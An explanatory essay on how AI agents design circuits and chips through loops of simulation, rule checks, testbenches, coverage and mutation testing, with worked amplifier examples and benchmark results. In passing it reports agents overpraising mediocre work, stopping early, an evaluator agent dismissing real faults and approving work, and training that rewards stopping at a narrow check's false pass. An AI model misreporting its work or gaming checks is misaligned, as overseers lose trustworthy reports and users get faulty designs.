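# Feedback loops and automated checks for AI agents in engineering, and why they matter more for models than for human engineers

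## Circuit design, its automated checks, and AI agents

Language-model agents now design electronic circuits. An agent proposes a design, runs simulators and rule checkers on it, reads the results and repairs what failed. Developers have built elaborate tests around this work, partly to steer the agents and partly to grade them. One example is EEBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) in which agents do electrical engineering. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reported that the benchmark is run by the developers of atopile, a tool for describing circuit boards in code. In a September 2026 discussion of EEBench on the forum Hacker News, a commenter with the username krupan was fascinated that people put so much effort into measuring language models when they had never gone that far for humans. The commenter added that EEBench's makers even seemed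 to have built a feedback harness so that the model could tell how well it was doing, and asked, "Why didn't anyone ever do this for human engineers?"

Testing a design is different from testing the engineer who made it. A company can simulate an amplifier a thousand times before building it without ever scoring the engineer who designed it. The assumption that engineers have worked without automated tests confuses the two. Most of the checks that agents run today are tools that engineers wrote for their own use, and each applies to a particular step in making a circuit.

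### From specification to measurement

A specification states in numbers what the circuit must do. In an invented example, a small amplifier on a chip must have a gain (the factor by which it multiplies a signal's voltage) of at least 10. Its bandwidth, by convention the frequency at which the gain has dropped to about 71 percent of its low-frequency value, must be at least 100 megahertz. It may draw no more than 0.2 milliwatts from a 1.8-volt supply.

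The designer starts with a schematic, a diagram of the components and the connections between them. The simplest candidate here has one transistor and one resistor. The input voltage controls the current through the transistor, and the resistor turns changes in that current back into changes in voltage. Roughly,

gain ≈ g × R

where g is the change in the transistor's current per volt of input and R is the resistance at the output. With a current of 100 microamperes, a g of 1 milliampere per volt and a resistor of 10 kilohms, the gain comes to 10 and the power to 0.18 milliwatts. On paper the amplifier just passes.

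The program that holds the schematic can already run an electrical rule check (ERC), which looks for wiring faults such as an unconnected pin. It can also export a netlist, a text list of the components and connections, for a SPICE simulation. SPICE calculates the circuit's voltages and currents from the netlist and from device models, which are equations for how the manufacturer's transistors behave. In this example, the device model includes leakage through the transistor, which the hand calculation left out. The leakage acts like a 50-kilohm resistor in parallel with the 10-kilohm one. Together they amount to 8.3 kilohms, so the gain is 8.3 and the amplifier fails. More current could raise the gain but would exceed the power limit. A wider transistor raises g to 1.25 at the same current, which brings the gain to 10.4.

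Designers of digital circuits write Verilog, a language that describes hardware as text, instead of drawing each transistor. A synthesis program translates the Verilog into a netlist of logic gates. Designers check the circuit with a testbench rather than a gain measurement. The testbench is code that feeds inputs to the simulated design and compares its outputs with what the designer expects. A testbench for an adder, for example, supplies pairs of numbers and checks the sums.

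Layout turns the netlist into geometry, the actual shapes of metal and silicon. A design rule check (DRC) tests whether those shapes obey the manufacturer's limits, for instance on the gap between two wires. A layout versus schematic check (LVS) works backwards from the shapes to a circuit and compares it with the schematic, which catches a wire that runs to the wrong terminal. An amplifier can satisfy both and still be too slow. Finding that out takes parasitic extraction, a calculation of the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wiring, followed by a second SPICE simulation with those values included. For this amplifier

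bandwidth ≈ 1 / (2πRC)

where C is the capacitance at the output. Before layout C was 150 femtofarads and the bandwidth 127 megahertz. If the wiring adds 50 femtofarads, the bandwidth drops to 95 megahertz and the amplifier fails again, although nobody has changed a component. The designer has to shorten the wires or go back to the schematic. AI agents run into the same trouble: Wong (2026), in *IC-Atlas*, a benchmark that takes agents from a chip's specification to its layout, found that they have difficulty accounting for interactions between design stages.

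Circuit board design follows much the same order. A printed circuit board (PCB) is an insulating sheet that carries finished chips and other parts, with copper tracks joining them. The board designer buys the parts, then places them and routes the tracks, often in KiCad, a free program with its own ERC and DRC. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Pearce, 2026) covers the life of a board from supply chains and specification through circuit design and layout to testing, assembly and distribution. Routing is a small part of that, as Posch pointed out when OpenAI advertised that its GPT-6 Astra model could turn a schematic into a fully routed board.

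The finished layout then goes to a manufacturer, a step chip designers call tape-out. When the chips come back, an engineer feeds a real signal into the amplifier and measures the output. This measurement is the first result that doesn't depend on equations for the transistor and the wiring.

### Why a late error costs more

In simulation, correcting the gain took one changed number and a few seconds of computing. After layout, the same correction means redrawing shapes and repeating all the layout checks. After fabrication, the engineer must first find the fault in a chip whose internal wires are mostly out of a probe's reach. The engineer must then redesign the circuit, repeat the checks, order new masks (the patterned plates used to print the layout onto silicon) and wait for another batch. By then, customers may own the faulty version.

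A software company that finds a bug after release sends out an update. *Week 13*, a course essay by Janapa Reddi and Tschand on verifying chips, cites Intel's Pentium processor, which had a flaw that no update could fix. Its division circuit returned wrong results for certain pairs of numbers. The fault was in the silicon, so Intel had to replace the processors. The 1994 episode cost the company $475 million.

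Boards are far more forgiving, at least for hobbyists. In the EEBench discussion, one commenter paid $178 for five assembled boards. Another received a six-dollar board with an error nobody had caught, and fixed it with an extra wire. But Posch notes that several independent engineers normally validate a commercial board, and that it must pass stringent tests before a production run.

Chip companies go further and divide the labour. In the traditional arrangement that Janapa Reddi and Tschand describe, designers write the implementation, other people write the properties it must satisfy, and software checks the implementation against those properties. The separation guards against shared mistakes, because a designer who misreads the specification will probably misread it again when writing the tests. Chip engineers had elaborate tests, and got the results back, long before anyone gave the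 job to a language model, so krupan's premise is wrong for chip designs.

### Agents and two kinds of harness

A language model alone produces text, so it can answer a request for the amplifier with a netlist but can't test it. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their output before it decides what to do next. It writes the netlist, runs SPICE, reads that the gain is 8.3 and edits the transistor. *EDA Bench*, a benchmark of 35 tasks from public open-hardware projects, reports that agents working on circuit boards search datasheets, edit KiCad projects, run design checks and try again after failures.

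To do this work, the model needs a program around it, called the agent harness, which gives it tools, files, instructions and memory, and runs its steps. For the amplifier, the agent harness might consist of a folder with the device models, a command that starts the simulator and a record of previous attempts. The verification harness is the set of checks for the task, with the scripts that run them and report the results. For the amplifier, it could be a short script that simulates the netlist and compares the gain, bandwidth and power with the specification. An engineer working without a language model could use this script unchanged but would not need the agent harness.

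People use "the harness" to mean two different things, which causes confusion. krupan meant the checks that show a model how it is doing. *EDA Bench* uses the word for the competitor, which receives a prompt and must produce a board. The difference matters when explaining a result. An agent may fail on the amplifier because its agent harness offers no simulator, or it may appear to succeed because the verification script reads the voltage at the wrong point in the circuit.

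Agents with good equipment of both kinds have improved a lot. In *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. A little over a year earlier, the models Anthropic was testing could not reliably lay out a board. Designing whole chips remains harder. Wong reports 396 runs by six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, in which 25.0 percent of the final digital designs and 35.2 percent of the analog ones qualified. A board designer connects finished chips by following their datasheets, whereas an agent on *IC-Atlas* has to design the inside of the chip and pass all of the functional tests, layout checks and post-layout analysis.

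### Three uses of one check

A check here means any automated procedure that can accept or reject a design. A simplified version of the amplifier script might check only whether the simulated gain reaches 10. The calculation is always the same, but its result can serve quite different purposes.

One use is to guide repair during the task. The script prints a gain of 8.3 against a required 10, the agent widens the transistor, and the next run prints 10.4. This cycle of returning the result to the agent and having it change the design is the feedback loop. It improves the amplifier but doesn't change the model, so in a new session with no record of this one, the model may well start with the same hand calculation and get 8.3 again.

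Developers can also use the check to train the model. The model designs the amplifier many times, and the script gives each attempt a mark of 1 for a gain of at least 10 and 0 for anything less. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make successful attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average mark is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each mark, which gives +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. Training reinforces whatever the two passing attempts did, and the change outlasts the session. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need tasks the model can sometimes complete.

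Companies do train models on circuit work. Asnaghi, Khazan and Elmgren, of the board manufacturer Diode Computers, write that their firm contributed to the training of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and later models. According to Anthropic, one of the simple tasks in this collaboration is reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs to run. A program can mark this task automatically by comparing the model's list of parts with a known good one. Asnaghi and colleagues say that models still struggle with radio-frequency design, power delivery and high-speed routing. In all of these, the exact shape of the copper affects how the circuit behaves, so marking an answer takes much more than comparing lists of parts.

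The remaining use is to score finished work. The agent hands in its netlist, and an evaluator runs the script and records a pass or a failure without sending anything back to the agent. Averaging these results over many tasks gives percentages like Wong's. A score can also reflect how the agent reached its final design. Wong's second measure adds up the best verified quality reached so far over the computation the agent uses, then lowers the total according to how many of the agent's checkpoints failed. Two agents could hand in identical amplifiers and get different scores because one had a valid design early and the other kept breaking its design.

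Benchmarks often use a single check for more than one purpose. On Frontier-Eng, a set of 47 engineering tasks, a verifier that the agent cannot edit returns results at every step and also supplies the final score. *EngDesign*, which covers several branches of engineering, has a protocol that gives the model its previous design along with the scores and performance figures from the evaluation. The protocol is explicitly meant to emulate how human engineers work, so at least one group of benchmark builders thinks engineers used this feedback loop first.

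Using the same check for repair and scoring is risky. Suppose the script measures the gain only at one kilohertz and at room temperature. An agent that repairs its design against this script may stop at an amplifier whose gain is 10.4 under those conditions but far too low at 100 megahertz, and scoring with the same script will count the design as a success. This is a false pass, meaning a design that somebody accepts or reports as passing although it does not meet the requirement. A held-out check, which the agent cannot see or run while it works, gives some protection. For the amplifier, it could be a simulation at 85 degrees Celsius and the full bandwidth, with the extracted parasitics included. If developers have also trained the model on the one-kilohertz script, the problem extends beyond this amplifier, because training has rewarded the model for stopping as soon as a design passes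 the script.

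## How the loop of proposing, testing and repairing works

A language-model agent runs the same basic cycle whatever its job. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agent harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request.

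That ending does not depend on whether the work is correct. An agent could write a netlist, report that the amplifier meets its specification and stop without running SPICE. Developers who want a working circuit therefore make the agent run checks and use the results to determine when it stops. The full loop has seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
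| 1. Read the specification | The customer's requirements | Pass criteria, each a quantity with a limit | The agent misreads or omits a requirement |
| 2. Propose a design | The criteria and the available parts | A netlist or a Verilog file | The file has invalid syntax or names a part that doesn't exist |
| 3. Run the checks | The design and the test scripts | Logs and measurements | The simulator crashes or finds no solution |
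| 4. Read the results | The logs | A list of failed criteria | The log is too long or too vague |
| 5. Locate the fault | The failed criteria and the design | A suspect component or line of code | Several causes fit the same symptom |
| 6. Repair | The suspect part | A new version of the design | The repair breaks something that worked |
| 7. Go back to step 3, or stop | The results so far and the remaining budget | An accepted design, or the best failed one | No rule says when to give up |

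*QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026) describes a system that writes Verilog from specification documents, and gives its version of steps 3 to 7 in a few lines of pseudocode. The system simulates the code and returns it if the tests pass. Otherwise it traces the errors back through the code, looks up the relevant passages of the specification and prompts the model for an edit. A counter ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds. Returning to the specification in every round is sensible because a misreading at step 1 could otherwise last for the whole run.

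### An amplifier with a gain of 100

Suppose a customer wants an amplifier with a gain of 100 and a bandwidth of at least 50 kilohertz, and the agent may use as many copies as it likes of one particular op-amp. An op-amp, short for operational amplifier, is a ready-made amplifier with a very large gain of its own. The designer adds two resistors that return part of the output to the input, which brings the gain down to a useful value. In a non-inverting stage, where the output rises when the input rises,

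gain = 1 + R₂ / R₁

Lowering the gain in this way increases the bandwidth. For this op-amp, gain times bandwidth is always about 1 megahertz, which datasheets list as the gain-bandwidth product.

The agent writes down two criteria, a gain between 98 and 102 at 1 kilohertz and a bandwidth of at least 50 kilohertz. It then proposes a single stage with resistors of 99 kilohms and 1 kilohm. The script reports a gain of 99.5, which passes, and a bandwidth of 10 kilohertz, which fails.

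The agent now has to work out why. Swapping in resistors of 9.9 kilohms and 100 ohms changes nothing, because their ratio is the same. Reducing the gain to 20 would raise the bandwidth to 50 kilohertz but fail the gain criterion. No choice of resistors lets a single stage meet both the gain and bandwidth criteria, so the agent puts two stages in series, each with a gain of 10 and therefore a bandwidth of 100 kilohertz.

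The pair has less bandwidth than either stage alone, because both lose gain as the frequency rises. At a frequency f in kilohertz, each stage has a gain of 10 / √(1 + (f/100)²). Multiplying the two gives

total gain = 100 / (1 + (f/100)²)

The bandwidth is the frequency at which the gain has dropped to 100/√2, or about 71. This happens when (f/100)² = √2 − 1, so f is about 64 kilohertz. The design meets both criteria, so the loop stops.

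The design may still be useless to the customer. Real op-amps have an input offset, a small unwanted voltage that acts like a battery in series with the input. Suppose it can reach 2 millivolts in each op-amp. Both stages amplify the first op-amp's offset, which becomes 200 millivolts. Only the second stage amplifies the second op-amp's offset, which becomes 20 millivolts. If the offsets have the same sign, the output is 220 millivolts with no signal. A sensor that produces 1 millivolt would add only 100 millivolts.

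The bandwidth check can't reveal this because it compares the size of an oscillation at the output with its size at the input, and a constant shift doesn't affect that comparison. Even a simulation of the constant voltages would show no offset if the op-amp model didn't include one. The offset may do no harm in an audio amplifier, where a capacitor at the output blocks constant voltages, but for the sensor it makes the accepted design a false pass.

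### Where the steps go wrong

The amplifier script prints two numbers, but simulating a digital circuit can produce hundreds of lines or more, listing the values of many signals at every clock tick. Narayanan, Subedar and Tickoo (2025), in *PEFA-AI*, report that large logs often overwhelm a model and lead it to invent things. Their system at Intel first shows the model the part of the log around the first mismatch. In later rounds, a small language model summarises the log. The model that writes the Verilog sees the testbench's output but not the testbench itself, because including the testbench used more text without significantly improving the results.

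How much history to keep is less settled. *AutoChip* (Thakur, Blocklove and colleagues, 2023) compared repair prompts that included every earlier attempt with prompts that included only the latest attempt and its errors. GPT-3.5 solved slightly more problems with the shorter prompts, and the paper suggests that the extra text may have confused it. *RTLDetective* (Javidnia, Zhang and Koushanfar, 2026) keeps the whole conversation, including rejected repairs, because a model that can't see them may try them again. Newer models handle long prompts better, which may explain the change.

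Sometimes a simulation produces no result. SPICE finds a circuit's voltages by guessing them and correcting the guess until it stops changing. If the guess never settles, the simulator doesn't converge, and the script has no gain to report. *SAFTAC* (2026), which trains open models for analog design, has separate repair instructions for this case. The model should first look for fragile biasing (the constant voltages and currents that keep transistors in their working range) and for points in the circuit that nothing holds at a definite voltage, rather than treat the failure as a missed specification. Widening a transistor to raise the gain makes no sense until the circuit has a stable operating point.

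The verification harness can also cause failures. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a model wrote SPICE netlists for 150 circuits, and 79 of them failed to run. Malformed syntax caused 31 failures, and convergence or similar numerical trouble caused 4. Another 14 produced an error message too unclear to trace. Nine broke a naming rule that came from PySpice, the software layer between the script and the simulator, rather than from the simulator. An agent in a loop would have had to fix those names to get past PySpice, even if the circuit was correct.

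Locating a fault is especially hard in digital designs, where a wrong value can pass through many signals before it reaches an output. *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (2026) deals with large register-transfer-level (RTL) codebases, meaning Verilog that describes how values move between storage elements at each clock cycle. Without a record of what happened in each cycle, the agent finds many causes consistent with what it can read. It tries them one at a time and never reaches a working design.

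Javidnia and colleagues use the simulator to narrow down where a bug is. A small model predicts what the internal signals should have been just before the failure, and the simulator runs the test again with those values forced onto the signals. For example, if an adder gives a wrong sum and forcing its carry signal to 1 corrects it, the logic that produces the carry is a likely source of the bug. A larger model then writes the repair. Their system fixed 86.1 percent of 194 bugs, counting a bug as fixed when the final code passed every test. The same repair model fixed 40.7 percent with one attempt and no tools.

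A repair can make things worse, so many systems keep the old version until tests show that the new one is acceptable. *VeriTrace* (2026) accepts an edit only if the number of wrong outputs falls, and otherwise restores the previous code. Javidnia and colleagues also accept an edit that leaves the score unchanged. If the amplifier were scored by the number of criteria it fails, lowering the gain to 20 would fix the bandwidth but make the gain too low, so one criterion would fail before and after. The strict rule would discard that change, while the lenient one would continue from the worse starting point. But the strict rule can also block a repair that needs two edits before any output improves.

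### When to stop

The loop also needs a way to end when the design doesn't work. Li and Kim (2026), in *SABLE*, connect language models to commercial analog design software while hiding the chip manufacturer's confidential process data and proprietary schematic details from them. One of their tasks is a two-stage op-amp. Their loop can stop for six reasons:

- Every required measurement passes.
- The agent has used up its iterations, 15 in the op-amp task.
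- The agent keeps submitting the same failing values.
- The model breaks the required reply format again after one request to correct it.
- The first iteration produces neither a simulation nor a proposal.
- In an oscillator task, the oscillation stays too weak for three iterations in a row.

The agent harness calculates passes and failures itself, so a model's claim of success has no effect. At the end, it restores the best design, which may not be the last one. It also records whether new component values reached the simulator, because Li and Kim found that an open session could fail to accept new values, and the next result could then describe the old circuit.

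*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a loop with no stopping rule. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Whenever an agent finished a task, a script started another session. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed the process running it.

Agents also stop too early. Anthropic reports that during long programming runs, some models start wrapping up when they judge that they are near the limit of their context window, the most text a model can process at once. Its agents also tended to praise their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A stopping rule based on the agent's opinion would accept much of that work.

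### Tools, criteria, versions and notes

Most of the remedies are ordinary engineering tools, adapted for an agent that works in text. An engineer can see the problem at once on a plot of gain against frequency, but an agent does better with a command-line tool, a program that is run by typing a command and prints its results as text. For the amplifier, one line of output is enough, such as "bandwidth 10 kHz, required 50 kHz, fail".

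Carlini limited test output to a few lines and sent the rest to a file, where the word ERROR and the cause of each error were on the same line so that a text search would find both. Carlini also added an option to run a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests, because the agents couldn't tell how much time had passed and would spend hours on testing. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), from OpenAI, describes error messages that include repair instructions. A similar message for the amplifier might add that the gain times bandwidth of one op-amp stage can't exceed 1 megahertz.

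Written pass criteria define in advance what counts as finished. In Anthropic's programming runs, one agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and another agent reviewed the proposal before any coding began. Their agreement for one part of a game-making program had 27 criteria. Work that fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria went back with an explanation. The criteria matter more than the process of agreeing on them. A third criterion for the amplifier, limiting the output to 10 millivolts with no input, would have sent the two-stage design back too, provided the simulation included the offset.

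Saved versions let the agent undo a bad repair and see which change caused a failure. Programmers already do this with version control, software that stores every state of a project's files, and it works equally well for netlists and Verilog. Late in Carlini's project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini made the tests run automatically on every change to block any that broke existing code.

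Work notes make up for the model's lack of memory between sessions. Carlini's agents kept progress files and, when stuck on a bug, lists of approaches that had failed. *AnalogAgent* (2026) turns past errors into rules. In a 30-round attempt to design a comparator, a circuit that indicates which of two voltages is higher, early netlists defined the same element twice. The system recorded a rule that every transistor needs a unique name, and these errors became less frequent.

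Notes can grow so long that they hinder the agent. Lopopolo's team put all its guidance in one large file, which crowded out the task and soon contained outdated rules. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. Parts of an agent harness also go out of date. Anthropic restarted its agents with fresh context to keep them from stopping too early, then dropped the restarts when a newer model no longer needed them.

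### How much an imperfect check helps

A simple calculation shows why developers take this trouble. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's proposals are right, and a check catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. Out of 1,000 proposals, all 900 right ones pass, along with 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 910 accepted designs, 98.9 percent are right. When the check rejects a design, the agent tries again until one passes.

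For any p and d, right designs pass with probability p and wrong ones with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Dividing the right ones by everything that passes gives

probability that an accepted design is right = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The gain from 0.9 to 0.989 per step compounds over a long task. If a task needs 50 steps in a row to be right, the chance of success without checks is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. With a check after every step, it is 0.989⁵⁰, or about 58 percent.

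Better checks and better models help about equally here. Reducing the share of wrong designs that the check misses from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the chance of completing all 50 steps to about 95 percent. Reducing the model's error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, with the original check, has about the same effect. A team can improve the check by writing more tests, even if it can't retrain the model.

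The formula assumes that retries are independent, so each attempt has the same 90 percent chance whatever went wrong before, but real agents get stuck. Suppose the model doesn't know how to complete a step and makes ten different wrong proposals. If the check has a 10 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Each extra attempt adds to the risk of a false pass, which is another reason to limit retries.

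It also assumes that the check never rejects a correct design. A check that sometimes does so wastes attempts and, worse, prompts the agent to change something that worked. If the check rejects every correct design, as a faulty naming rule might, the loop can end only when a wrong design passes or the budget runs out.

The most doubtful assumption is that the check catches wrong designs regardless of what caused the mistake. If the same model writes the design and its test, it can carry one misreading into both. Chip companies reduce this risk by dividing the work. For such a mistake d is zero, and the formula gives p, as if there were no check. If only 40 of the 100 wrong designs come from a shared misreading, all 40 pass, along with 6 of the other 60. Then only 900 of the 946 accepted designs are right, and the chance of completing 50 steps falls from 58 percent to about 8 percent.

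Using another agent as the judge does not guarantee independence. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions. A test can also pass without examining anything, a fault known as vacuous verification. *Closing the Loop* (Tarighat, Gubbi and colleagues), a survey of agents that use chip design tools, warns that autonomous feedback loops can amplify this fault.

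### From four repairs to 43 days

Early versions of the loop were simple. AutoChip, which Thakur and colleagues introduced in November 2023 as the first fully automated system of its kind, compiled a model's Verilog, ran a testbench and sent any errors back to the model, by default up to ten times. Before that, a person had to inspect the code and tell the model what was wrong.

In one task, GPT-3.5 had to join six five-bit inputs, add two 1 bits at the end and cut the resulting 32 bits into four equal outputs. Its first answer failed 25 of 26 tests. The feedback listed the inputs, the model's outputs and the correct outputs for each failed test. The next three versions cut the bits in the wrong places, although each passed more tests than the one before. On the fourth repair, the model added the two 1 bits before cutting, and every test passed.

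RTLFixer, from the same month, focused on Verilog that didn't compile. It let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, and look up reference material. It corrected about 98.5 percent of the compilation errors in a set of 212 faulty files. Fixing compilation errors is easier than producing a working circuit, since a compiler usually identifies the faulty line, and code that compiles can still produce wrong results.

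AutoChip's later history supports the worry about shared mistakes. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that AutoChip's developers had tried having the model write both the design and the testbench. The testbenches weren't good enough, and AutoChip now requires the user to supply one.

By 2026 the loop could run for hours on a single task. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began with an empty project in August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines for a product that hundreds of people inside the company had used. Individual runs often lasted more than six hours. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, mainly built what Codex needed. When Codex failed, they asked which tool or piece of information was missing and had Codex add it to the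 project.

Much of that effort went into letting the agent see the results of its work. Codex could start the application, operate it in a browser and search its logs. Given a bug report, it could reproduce the failure, write a fix and run the application again to confirm it. Lopopolo calls this work "harness engineering", which covers both kinds of harness. Lopopolo cautions that the results depend heavily on how the team built this project and shouldn't be expected on other projects without a similar investment.

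The team allowed changes into the product with few blocking checks because it judged that fixing mistakes later would be less of a burden than holding changes back. A chip designer can do this only until the design is sent for manufacturing (tape-out).

Normal Computing, which makes agent software for chip design, used the loop to build verification tools. *Building an Open-Source Verilog Simulator with AI* (Ahle, 2026) describes how one engineer directed agents for 43 days in January and February to extend CIRCT, an open-source toolset that could translate Verilog but not run a testbench. The agents added 580,430 lines of code in 2,968 commits, including a simulator and tools for proving properties of a design.

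The agents' shared engineering log recorded 1,554 rounds of work. Many features took three to five rounds to pass their tests, and some took more than 20. At first, one model kept reverting changes that other agents had made in parallel, but a newer version of that model did not.

The job suited agents because the language has a public standard and other people had already written a large set of tests for compliance with it. The agents could therefore measure their progress without writing their own tests. Speed also mattered, and even after work to improve it, the simulator was still 100 to 1,000 times slower than competing ones.

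An error in a simulator is also more serious than an error in a single circuit, because it can hide faults in every design tested with it. Ahle thinks verifying chips is harder for AI than writing the simulator was, because there is no easy way to tell when a chip has been tested enough. A new chip has no public test suite, so somebody has to decide what to check.

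## What each kind of check can and cannot detect

The table shows what each check can find, ordered roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because a check can take thousands of times longer on a complete processor than on a small block.

| Check | Takes in | Returns | Typical time | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Verilog files | Errors with line numbers | Seconds | A signal that nobody declared | An adder that subtracts |
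| Lint | Verilog files | Warnings about suspicious code | Seconds | A 64-bit result stored in 32 bits | A wrong constant |
| ERC | A schematic | A list of wiring faults | Seconds | An input pin left unconnected | A pin connected to the wrong circuit |
| Simulation with a testbench | The design, test inputs and expected outputs | Mismatches and signal values | Seconds for a block, days for a whole chip | A wrong output for a tested input | A wrong output for an untested input |
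| Coverage | A record of the simulation | The share of the code that ran | Slightly longer than the simulation | A branch that no test reached | A wrong output that no test compared |
| Formal proof | The design and required properties | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | Minutes to days | A fault that needs a very rare input | A requirement that nobody wrote down |
| DRC | The layout and the manufacturer's limits | The location of each violation | Seconds for a board, hours for a large chip | Two wires too close together | A well-spaced wire to the wrong place |
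| LVS | The layout and the schematic | Differences between them | Seconds to hours | A wire to the wrong terminal | A mistake in the schematic itself |
| Simulation after parasitic extraction | The circuit with its wiring resistance and capacitance | Voltages and currents | Minutes to days | An amplifier slowed by its wiring | An effect that the device models omit |
| Measurement | A built board or chip | Real signals | Minutes, after days or weeks of manufacturing | A fault that the models omit | A fault under conditions nobody tried |

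### Compiling, lint and ERC

A compiler checks whether Verilog follows the rules of the language. Lint flags code that is legal but probably wrong. Both are fast enough for an agent to run after every edit. But neither has information about what the circuit is meant to do, so an adder written with a minus sign instead of a plus sign passes both.

ERC does a similar job for schematics, but a schematic can have no wiring faults and still describe a different circuit from the one the user asked for. *SchGen* (2026), a system that generates KiCad schematics, requires its output to have no critical ERC errors, such as short circuits and conflicting connections, and measures netlist accuracy separately.

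### Why simulation can't try everything

Take a circuit that compares two 64-bit numbers and outputs 1 if they are equal. Each number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so the number of possible pairs is

2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

A simulator that tried a billion pairs per second would need about 10²² years. The comparator is an easy case because it has no memory. In a circuit with storage elements, the output also depends on earlier inputs, so the order of the tests matters too.

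Engineers therefore test a sample, often a random one. If a fault affects a share q of all inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 10,000 random tests have only about a 0.005 percent chance of missing it. They are much less likely to find rarer faults. Suppose a comparator that checks whether two 64-bit numbers are equal is broken and always outputs 0. It is wrong only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair out of 2⁶⁴. A billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding the fault. A single test with 7 on both inputs would find it, but someone has to think of that test.

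### Why coverage is not correctness

Coverage helps find missing tests. Line coverage is the share of the design's lines that ran during simulation, and branch coverage is the share of alternatives that ran, such as the two sides of an "if". If the comparator's code has a separate branch for equal numbers, a coverage report after those billion tests would show that the branch never ran.

*AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a feedback loop around such reports. The system receives a Verilog design, its written specification and a map of its control registers, the storage locations through which software operates the circuit. A language model writes a set of tests, and a simulator measures their coverage. The model then gets a list of the parts of the design that did not run and writes another test, for up to five rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the process took about 150 seconds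 and cost about $0.11 per design. When the same model had to write everything in one answer, it did not produce a working test environment for any of the nine designs.

The table gives the results with Claude. The last four designs come from OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, and are much larger than the others.

| Design | Tests that passed | Line coverage | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
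| Serial port | 100% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| General-purpose pins | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Timer | 91% | 97.7% | 100% |
| AES encryption | 100% | 37.0% | 93.1% |
| HMAC message authentication | 36% | 61.3% | 93.3% |
| OpenTitan serial port | 100% | 76.3% | 90.9% |
| OpenTitan AES | 55% | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| OpenTitan HMAC | 55% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| OpenTitan timer | 91% | 82.6% | 100% |

Claude averaged 74.5 percent line coverage and 88.4 percent branch coverage. Two open models scored lower, Llama 3.3 with 69.1 and 82.3 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder with 64.9 and 76.7 percent.

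Every test of the smaller AES design passed, yet 63 percent of its lines never ran, so the pass rate was a poor measure of how much had been tested. To encrypt anything, a test must load a key and a message, start the circuit, wait for it to finish and read the result. The generated tests mostly read and wrote individual registers and barely exercised the encryption itself. That part probably has many lines but few branches, which would explain why branch coverage was so high. All three models got stuck at about 37 percent line coverage. The coverage report listed the lines they had missed, but the system had no way to build the long sequence needed to reach them.

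Full coverage doesn't show that a design is correct either. A testbench could run every line of an adder without checking the sum, and would then accept any adder at 100 percent coverage. Even tests that do compare outputs vary a lot in quality. Large test suites tend both to cover more code and to find more faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which deals with software written by agents, cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that controlled for the size of the suite and found that coverage was not strongly correlated with its ability to find faults.

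Goli and colleagues ran their tests on designs without deliberate faults, so their figures show how much of each design the tests exercised but not how many bugs the tests would catch.

### Breaking a design on purpose

Mutation testing directly measures a testbench's ability to detect faults. The evaluator inserts one small fault into a correct design, such as changing a "less than" to "greater than", and runs the testbench. This is repeated with many different faults, and the mutation score is the share that the testbench catches. Some changes have no effect on the outputs, so even a perfect testbench can't always reach 100 percent.

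Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, used inserted faults to audit the testbenches in RTLLM, a widely used set of tasks in which models write Verilog. Of its 50 designs, 46 were suitable for the audit, and their testbenches caught 440 of the 775 inserted faults, or 57 percent. Thirteen of the 46 testbenches caught every fault, and the other 33 fell below Bhadra's threshold of 95 percent.

Three testbenches caught none of the inserted faults. One, for an 8-bit adder, accepted a version with its sum inverted. Another accepted a square-wave generator with an inverted output. These designs had few inserted faults, only one in the adder's case, but a test should always catch faults this basic. The testbenches also did worse on larger designs. Among the third of designs with the most inserted faults, the median score was 61 percent, compared with 100 percent among the third with the fewest.

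Bhadra also found that RTLLM's own solution for a division circuit failed its testbench, returning a wrong result for 123 divided by 123. An agent in a repair loop might instead face a faulty testbench that fails a correct circuit, and it couldn't tell the two cases apart from the pass or fail result alone.

Good testbenches are hard to write, even for someone looking for these problems. Bhadra first reported that all 60 testbenches in a set built for the audit had reached 95 percent. After two corrections to the method, 46 had.

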